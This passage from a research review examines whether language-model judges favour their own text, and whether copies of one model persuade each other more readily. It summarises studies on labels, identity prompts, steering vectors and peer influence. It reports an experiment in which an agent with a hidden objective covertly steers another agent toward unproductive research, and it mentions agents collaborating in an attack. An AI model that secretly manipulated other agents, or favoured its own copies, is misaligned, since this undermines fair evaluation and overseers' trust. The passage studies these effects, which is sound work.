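On average, the "other" label lowered ratings by almost twice as much as the "own" label raised them. Much of a judge's apparent preference for its own work may therefore come from lower ratings for work labelled as another model's.

A smaller test used the ten models' research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a common style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall ratings by about 0.20 points and novelty ratings by 0.24 compared with the "other" label, but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12. If judges favoured everything labelled as their own, feasibility ratings should have risen too.

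Earlier evidence on labels is mixed. Panickssery and colleagues also swapped the labels on some pairs of summaries. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference for either model on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either collection.

In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues repeated the rankings for 200 questions with the name of the model shown beside each answer. These labels slightly reduced average self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, a statistically significant change. Among individual judges, only Claude Opus 5 showed a clear reduction after correction for the number of tests.

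A judge that sees its own name might try to avoid favouring itself, much as people discount ease once they notice its cause. The experiment also differed from the one on story elements in a more basic way. A judge shown the label "your own selection" can tell that the work is its own without knowing its name, which it would need to know if the label were "GPT-5.6 Sol".

### Telling a model which model it is

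Models can't always identify themselves by name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to write one of two model names beside each word in lists of positive and negative words, such as "love" and "war". In OpenAI's public chat interface, GPT-4o nearly always paired its own name with the positive words and its rival's with the negative ones. This preference disappeared when the researchers used OpenAI's API, which lets programs send prompts directly to a model.

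The researchers suspected that the public interface supplied an instruction beginning "You are ChatGPT" that the API did not. They added a sentence telling the model either its true identity or a false one. The table shows how often GPT-4o's pairings favoured GPT, where 50% means no preference.

| What GPT-4o was told | GPT against Gemini | GPT against Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | 98.4% | 90.1% |
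| API, no identity | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| API, "ChatGPT" | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| API, the rival's name | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash followed its assigned identity less completely. When the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, its preference for Gemini over GPT fell from 98.9% to 55.6% but did not reverse.

Merely mentioning a name doesn't explain these changes. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" contains the same name, but it didn't produce the same preference and often led the model to favour the rival. Models also favoured a fictional model called Kingo when the researchers told them they were Kingo, a name they can't have learned to associate with praise during training.

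Assigned identity also affected ratings in realistic scenarios, but less strongly. When GPT-4o was assigned the identity ChatGPT, it rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale and an otherwise similar candidate who praised Gemini at 4.98. When it was assigned the identity Gemini, it rated the candidate who praised Gemini slightly higher.

Lehr and colleagues argue that this isn't just role-play, because telling models to be neutral hardly reduced the effect. But a model playing a company's chatbot might still favour that company when told to be neutral, so this control can't fully exclude role-play.

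These experiments tested attitudes to names, companies and products, not whether a judge favours text that it wrote. They suggest a possible reason why names had so little effect in the medical study. If a judge could not identify its own name among the eight, the names could not have revealed which answer it had written. Ansari and colleagues would need to compare names with the phrase "your own answer" to test this explanation.

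### Changing a judge's internal activity

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to change a judge model's preferences by altering its internal activations. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models decided which summary was better, so the researchers could separate justified choices from unjustified ones.

The researchers used steering vectors, lists of numbers that they added to the judge model's internal activity while it processed a prompt. They built one kind by recording this activity when the judge made biased and unbiased choices, averaging each set and taking the difference between the averages. They found another kind by adjusting the numbers until the judge was more likely to choose the other model's summary.

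The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's original choice when the prompt hid authorship. The last row shows the results of further training on examples of good and bad choices, which changes the model's weights instead.

| Method | Unjustified choice of own summary | Justified choice of own summary | Justified choice of other summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vector from average activity | 97% | 87% | 23% |
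| Vector from optimisation | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Additional training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Both vectors corrected nearly all of the unjustified choices but also reversed many justified ones. The vector from average activity reversed almost nine in ten of the cases where the judge had correctly chosen its own summary. It seems to make the judge avoid its own text in general rather than remove an unfair advantage. Additional training corrected fewer unjustified choices but reversed far fewer justified ones.

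The experiment suggests that a fairly simple change in internal activity can control whether this judge chooses its own summary, even without an authorship label. It doesn't identify what that activity represents. The vector might affect recognition, a response to predictable wording or a preference for some feature of Llama's style. Barzdukas and colleagues could test the role of ease by applying the vector when Llama compares two summaries by other models. If the vector weakens a response to ease, Llama should become less likely to choose the more predictable summary. The experiment used one judge and one kind of text, so other judges may work differently.

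### What an account based on ease can explain

Ease of processing could explain much of the self-preference that appears without labels. A judge's own wrong answers are usually more predictable to it than another model's, which is consistent with the excess self-preference on MMLU. The medical study's results also fit this explanation if each judge's answers were more predictable to it than to the other judges. A judge may use predictability to decide whether it wrote a text. If so, recognition and preference would rise together even if recognition had no effect on preference. None of this is direct evidence that ease causes self-preference, because a shared style or shared standards could have similar effects.

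In 21 of the 54 results on equally wrong answers, the excess was zero or negative, which is harder to explain. If ease raised every judge's marks, the excess should have been positive wherever the judge's own answers were more predictable. Perhaps only some models respond to ease. In the news feed experiment, repetition affected Qwen2.5-7B's truth ratings much more than Llama-3.1-8B's, and on MMLU the excess was 10.3 points for Qwen and 0.3 for Llama. But on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Llama's excess was slightly larger, and two models are too few to establish a link.

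Predictability might also raise scores indirectly, by leading a judge model to identify the text as its own. If so, a label attributing the text to another model should override that identification and remove the advantage. Testing this requires false labels on texts of known perplexity. The medical study used only true labels, and the experiment on story elements didn't measure perplexity.

What a model is told about authorship or its own identity can change its judgements without changing how easy the text is to predict. The clearest evidence is the effect of labels on identical selections, where true and false labels changed ratings by almost the same amount. The familiarity hypothesis could explain an effect of labels if the added context helped a judge predict its own choices, but a false label should then help less than a true one. The preferences that follow an assigned name are also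 hard to attribute to ease, because "You are ChatGPT" and "You are not ChatGPT" both make the name familiar but have different effects.

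## Persuasion between copies of one model

Most self-preference experiments measure only how a model scores texts or chooses between them. In persuasion, a model that has already answered a question reads an argument for a different answer and switches to it. If another copy of the same model wrote the argument, the familiarity hypothesis suggests that it has an unearned advantage, because the reader finds the text easy to predict. But this familiarity might raise the score a model gives a text without making the model more likely to change its answer.

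### Preferring a text and changing an answer

A model that has concluded that a bridge design is unsafe may read two reports that call it safe, consistently judge the same one better, and still think the design is unsafe.

Self-preference between texts of similar quality could lead to very little persuasion on settled questions. In the formula that Chen and colleagues used for self-preference, a bias of 0.5 raises the probability of choosing one of two equally good texts from 50% to 62%. If ease of processing added the same bias to a claim that the model gave a 5% probability of being true, that probability would rise only to 8%, and the model would still answer no. Ease of processing might also affect how a model grades prose without affecting its judgments of what is true.

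Courts rely on the same distinction and can rule against a side even if they admire its argument. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a legal decision-maker has to decide the case itself, whereas a debate judge decides who argued better.

Persuasion can also happen without any preference for a text. A model may change its answer just because another model disagrees, before reading any argument.

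### A preference for other models' text

In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) studied preference using choices that resembled real decisions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote advertisements for 109 products and abstracts for 100 scientific papers. Various models then compared each generated text with the human original for the same item and recommended which product to buy or which paper to include in a literature review. The researchers presented every pair in both orders.

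The table shows how often each model chose the item with the model-written text. The last row shows the choices of human research assistants, leaving out cases where they had no preference.

| Chooser | Products, GPT-3.5 text | Products, GPT-4 text | Papers, GPT-3.5 text | Papers, GPT-4 text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 89% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 88% | 60% | 77% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 79% | 95% | 67% | 82% |
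| Llama-3-70b | 64% | 89% | 54% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 52% | 53% | 50% | 52% |
| People | 34% | 30% | 53% | 65% |

For products, most models favoured the model-written text, while people favoured the human-written text. For papers, people also tended to choose GPT-4's abstracts, so the models may simply have been choosing better abstracts. The human comparison is preliminary and small, with 214 to 322 choices per column. Some models also often picked whichever text came first, which pulls their percentages towards 50%.

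The preference extended to text by other models. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's advertisements over human ones more often than it chose its own. Mixtral wrote none of the texts but favoured the model-written ones more strongly than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did. This is consistent with the familiarity hypothesis if text by one model is usually easy for other models to predict, but Laurito and colleagues did not measure perplexity. GPT-4's advertisements might also have had some other quality that appeals to models and not to people.

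None of these choosers had made an earlier choice that they could abandon, so the experiment can't show persuasion. Neither can *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), in which a model screens job applications that a model may have written, because a model can rank one applicant above another without giving up a view it already held.

### What the familiarity hypothesis predicts

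Suppose a copy of model M has answered a question and then reads an unsigned message arguing for a different answer. If claims are more convincing when they are easier to process, the copy should change its answer more often when another copy of M wrote the message than when a different model, N, wrote an equally good one. This assumes that M's text is easier for M to predict than N's.

A simple comparison of the two rates isn't enough, because N may just be a poor persuader. Nor is it enough to compare M and N as readers of M's messages, because M may change its answers easily whoever writes to it. Testing all four combinations removes both problems. If M→N is the share of N's answers that change after it reads a message by M, then

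same-model advantage = ½ × [(M→M + N→N) − (M→N + N→M)]

Each model's general persuasiveness as a writer is added once and subtracted once, as is its general gullibility as a reader, so both cancel out. If this advantage were close to zero for many pairs of models, using arguments that were matched in quality but clearly different in perplexity, the hypothesis would be wrong about persuasion even if it were right about marks.

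The effect should also be graded. Awuni and colleagues showed that judges find answers from their own model family easier to predict than other answers, so a message from a related model should usually be more persuasive than one from an unrelated model but less persuasive than one from a copy. This order should depend on perplexity rather than ancestry, so a related model that writes very conventional prose might be more persuasive than a copy. If a copy's least predictable messages changed as many answers as its most predictable ones, given equally good arguments, that would count against the hypothesis.

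A sharper test is to rewrite M's message in N's style without changing the argument. If ease of processing makes a message persuasive, the rewrite should persuade M less and N more. The test needs both results, because a clumsy paraphrase would persuade every reader less. If M had higher perplexity on the rewrite but changed its answers just as often, ease of processing would not explain why the original was persuasive.

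Finally, the hypothesis predicts that a model will give a claim more weight when several copies repeat it, because each message makes the claim more predictable. This should happen even when the copies share the same mistakes, in which case their agreement adds no more evidence than paraphrases of a single document would.

This is a weak test on its own, because the reader might also be counting the copies as separate sources. A better test would hold the number of messages constant and vary their style. If fluency makes messages more persuasive, five in the reader's own style should be more persuasive than five in another model's style. If both sets were equally persuasive, the extra weight would probably come from counting each copy as a separate source.

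The main rival is that readers respond to what they are told about the author. The two accounts make different predictions when only one of them applies:

| Message | If only ease matters | If only the stated author matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy's text, unsigned | More persuasive than a stranger's | No advantage |
| A related model's text, unsigned | In between | No advantage |
| A stranger's text with a false label naming the reader's own model | No gain | More persuasive |
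| A copy's text in a stranger's style, with a true label | Less persuasive than the original | As persuasive as the original |

A reader that recognised a copy's text without a label might also give it extra weight, so the first row can't rule out every explanation based on authorship. Because copies share beliefs, a copy may also choose reasons that fit what the reader already accepts, and this advantage would remain after paraphrasing.

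### When two models disagree

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the first prediction. The study used seven open models and three tasks with two possible answers each: judging whether a comment is sarcastic, judging whether a statement's sentiment is positive or negative, and answering yes-or-no commonsense questions. Each model answered every item ten times and gave short explanations. It then received its own earlier answer and explanation, together with an opposing answer and explanation from a peer, and answered again. The peer was either a different model or another run of the same one.

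Influence is the increase in the probability that a model gives its peer's answer after reading the peer's explanation. If a model called a comment sarcastic in none of ten attempts before reading the explanation and in eight of ten afterward, the influence is 0.8. Where a model had given both answers, the researchers added its shifts in the two directions, so the maximum is still 1. The table compares each model's response to a copy of itself with its average response to three other models.

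| Reader | Sarcasm, copy | Sarcasm, others | Commonsense, copy | Commonsense, others | Sentiment, copy | Sentiment, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 27B | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Llama 70B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Copies had more influence than other models in eight of the twelve comparisons, and the average difference across all twelve was 0.065. Without GPT-OSS on sarcasm, the average falls to 0.02. Other models swayed Llama more than its own copies did on all three tasks, so sharing weights with the writer doesn't reliably make a reader easier to persuade.

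For two pairs of models, the reported scores on sarcasm are complete enough to remove the effects of general persuasiveness and gullibility. Llama's influence was 0.51 on itself and 0.13 on Qwen. Qwen's was 0.43 on itself and 0.53 on Llama. The same-model advantage is therefore

½ × [(0.51 + 0.43) − (0.13 + 0.53)] = 0.14

The same calculation for Llama and GPT-OSS gives about 0.25. The comparison has a serious flaw, although its results appear to favour the familiarity hypothesis. Two copies of a model can disagree only about items on which its answer varies, which for Qwen were 5% of the sarcasm items. Different models can also disagree about items on which each model's own answer never varies. The exchanges between copies therefore covered only items on which the reader's answer already varied, while those between different models also included items on which it was stable.

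This may explain the large gap for GPT-OSS, the only model whose answers after the exchange clearly depended on how certain it had been before. It would tend to keep its answers against other models on items where it was certain, but its exchanges with itself could not include such items. A fairer test would use only items on which both models had given mixed answers.

Persuasion depended more on which model was reading than on which was writing. Across models and tasks, average susceptibility had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for average persuasiveness. Gemma was easy to persuade on every task, with average scores from 0.78 to 0.89. Models that gave the most consistent answers alone tended to be the most susceptible, so certainty did not generally make models harder to persuade. These differences between readers don't rule out a same-model advantage, but they could easily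 hide one in a study with few models.

### How much depended on the wording

Laustsen and colleagues repeated the sarcasm task without explanations, so the reader saw only two opposing answers. Qwen's influence on Llama fell only from 0.53 to 0.45. Most of the influence therefore didn't require explanations, so how easy they were to read can't account for it.

The effect on Qwen was the opposite. Llama's influence on it rose from 0.13 to 0.53 when the explanations were missing, and to 0.76 when the researchers instead removed Qwen's entire earlier response. Qwen may have kept its answer because its own explanation was more familiar than Llama's, as the familiarity hypothesis suggests. It may equally have done so because of a tendency to stay consistent, or because it rated its own reasons as better.

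Another variation comes close to separating the effect of a text from the effect of its apparent author. The researchers swapped the two responses, so that the reading model's own earlier answer and explanation were presented as the peer's, and the peer's as its own. If a model finds its own text especially persuasive, it should do so even when the text appears to come from the peer.

| Reader | Other model's response shown as the peer's | Own response shown as the peer's |
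| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS, paired with Llama | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Llama, paired with GPT-OSS | 0.58 | 0.43 |

In either role, both GPT-OSS and Llama were swayed more by GPT-OSS's explanations than by Llama's. GPT-OSS's explanations averaged 23 words and usually gave reasons, while Llama's averaged 7 and often only asserted an answer, as in "Tone implies annoyance or frustration." Giving an argument seems to have mattered more here than a familiar style. Presenting text as the reader's own also did not make it reliably more persuasive, which is evidence against a simple authorship account.

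There is little evidence on related models. Within the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, larger models were more persuasive overall, mostly because they had more influence on copies of themselves. When a large and a small model argued with each other, the larger one was not consistently more persuasive. This pattern might be another sign of familiarity, but it has the same flaw as the main comparison, and Laustsen and colleagues did not report perplexity. To test whether the influence of related models falls between that of copies and unrelated models, they would need to compare related and unrelated models on the same items and check how predictable each explanation was to the model reading it.

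Exchanges between copies also improved accuracy less than exchanges between different models did. Mistakes shared by the copies could explain this, but the items on which a model's answers vary may also be harder.

### Persuaders with a goal

In these exchanges the peer had explained its answer without trying to convince anyone. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instead instructed some agents to persuade. (An agent here is a model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools.) In one of their environments, two agents worked on a research problem and shared a forum and files. One had a hidden objective to steer the other towards an unproductive line of research. Another model then read the record and scored how far the second agent had moved in that direction. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a change of course.

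The hidden objective raised the rate of such changes by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade another copy of itself.

Sonnet was a strong persuader in general. Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast each produced large increases against at least two of the three target models. Sonnet's result against itself could therefore reflect its skill as a persuader or its susceptibility as a target, without any contribution from shared weights. A test of shared weights would have to compare all four combinations of persuader and target for two models, as in the formula above, and also measure perplexity.

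Even a clear same-model advantage in this setting could have causes other than fluency. An agent that wants to convince a copy of itself can pick reasons that it would find convincing, and these might persuade the copy whatever style they are written in. To keep the project moving, the target may also follow a colleague's suggestion without believing that the new direction is better.

Real incidents are even harder to interpret. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an account of how agents collaborated during the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, but this kind of observation can't separate the effect of familiar text from the effect of shared goals and instructions.

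The legal study by Suttle and Lillis has a promising design for this question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides of 15 appeal cases that had divided the human judges. Twenty model set-ups, including versions of the first three advocates, then decided the cases after reading one argument for each side, each by a different advocate. Because each advocate appeared on either side at random, any consistent advantage must come from its arguments rather than the merits of the cases.

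Their measure of persuadability, however, removes the information needed here:

persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

Suppose Claude argues against GPT-5.1 in 100 hypothetical trials. If Claude judges them and awards itself 70 wins, the measure is |70 − 30| / 200 = 0.2. If GPT-5.1 judges the same trials and awards itself 70 wins, the measure is again 0.2, and each judge has favoured itself. But the measure would also be 0.2 for both judges if both awarded Claude 70 wins because it argued better. Counting each side's wins separately for each judge would distinguish the two cases, and the published data should allow this.

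### Several copies in a network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents, with all agents in a simulation running the same model. One persuader argued for a policy, and in some simulations a second argued against it. After each of ten rounds, the other agents answered a seven-point question about the policy, and the researchers used the probabilities of the seven options to calculate each agent's position between 0 and 1.

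In simulations with two persuaders, reading a persuader's posts predicted a shift in an agent's position in the next round. Reading posts in which other agents passed on a persuader's view was more weakly associated with a shift. This fits the prediction that repetition by several copies makes a view more persuasive, but it can't show why. A relayed post may contain new reasons, and readers may treat it as a sign that others agree. The agents also received a description of their own current position, so an early shift could reinforce itself. None of the simulations mixed different models, so they can't show whether copies relayed views more effectively than different models would have.

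Agents usually moved from the model's default view towards the persuader's when there was one persuader, but their average positions ended much closer to the default when there were two. Both persuaders were copies of the target model, so both presumably wrote in a style that was easy for it to process. If a familiar style is more persuasive, both sides had that advantage, and the model's existing leanings could determine the outcome. Copies that argue with one another may therefore return to their shared default view, even when it is mistaken.

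The seven-point question detected changes that the agents rarely stated in their posts. A researcher who only read the posts would have missed much of the persuasion, and only collecting marks for each post would not have measured persuasion either.

### When only the label changes

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested the authorship account directly. Twelve open models answered questions involving line lengths, exam knowledge and logic. Each then saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. The researchers varied only what they said about the peers' group. Without any group labels, models abandoned the answers they had given alone for the peers' wrong ones 13.3% of the time.

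| Kind of label | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary groups, Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and people | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Labels clearly affected how much weight the models gave to the same wrong answer. Ease of processing can't explain this, because the answer was the same under every label. The increase under the label of a model's own family was not statistically significant, though ten of the twelve models showed one. Much of the uncertainty came from one small Llama model that was unusually likely to follow any unlabelled majority. The increase became significant when the researchers excluded that model, but they did so after seeing the results.

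A label naming the model's own family had no larger effect than one assigning the model to Group Blue. The models therefore seem to respond to being told that they belong with the peers, with no special preference for their own family. The "other" label mattered more than the "own" label, as it did for the single judges that rated labelled story selections. However, GPT was always the other family, so part of the reduction under the "other" label may reflect what the models had learned about GPT in particular.

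Claims about reliability had a stronger effect. When the researchers described the peers as "safety-aligned", without saying whether the model itself was, the model followed them 19.6% of the time. When they described the peers as not safety-aligned, it followed them 6.2% of the time.

Most of the group effects disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason before answering. Without labels, the models followed the wrong majority 6.7% of the time. With labels, the averages were 8.1% for a majority from the model's own group and 5.6% for one from the other group, and neither differed significantly from 6.7%. Small effects remained for the arbitrary groups. This is encouraging for people who build systems of agents, but each question had a single correct answer that a model can often work out for itself. Reasoning may help less when a copy argues for a plausible mistake that the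 reader is also inclined to make.
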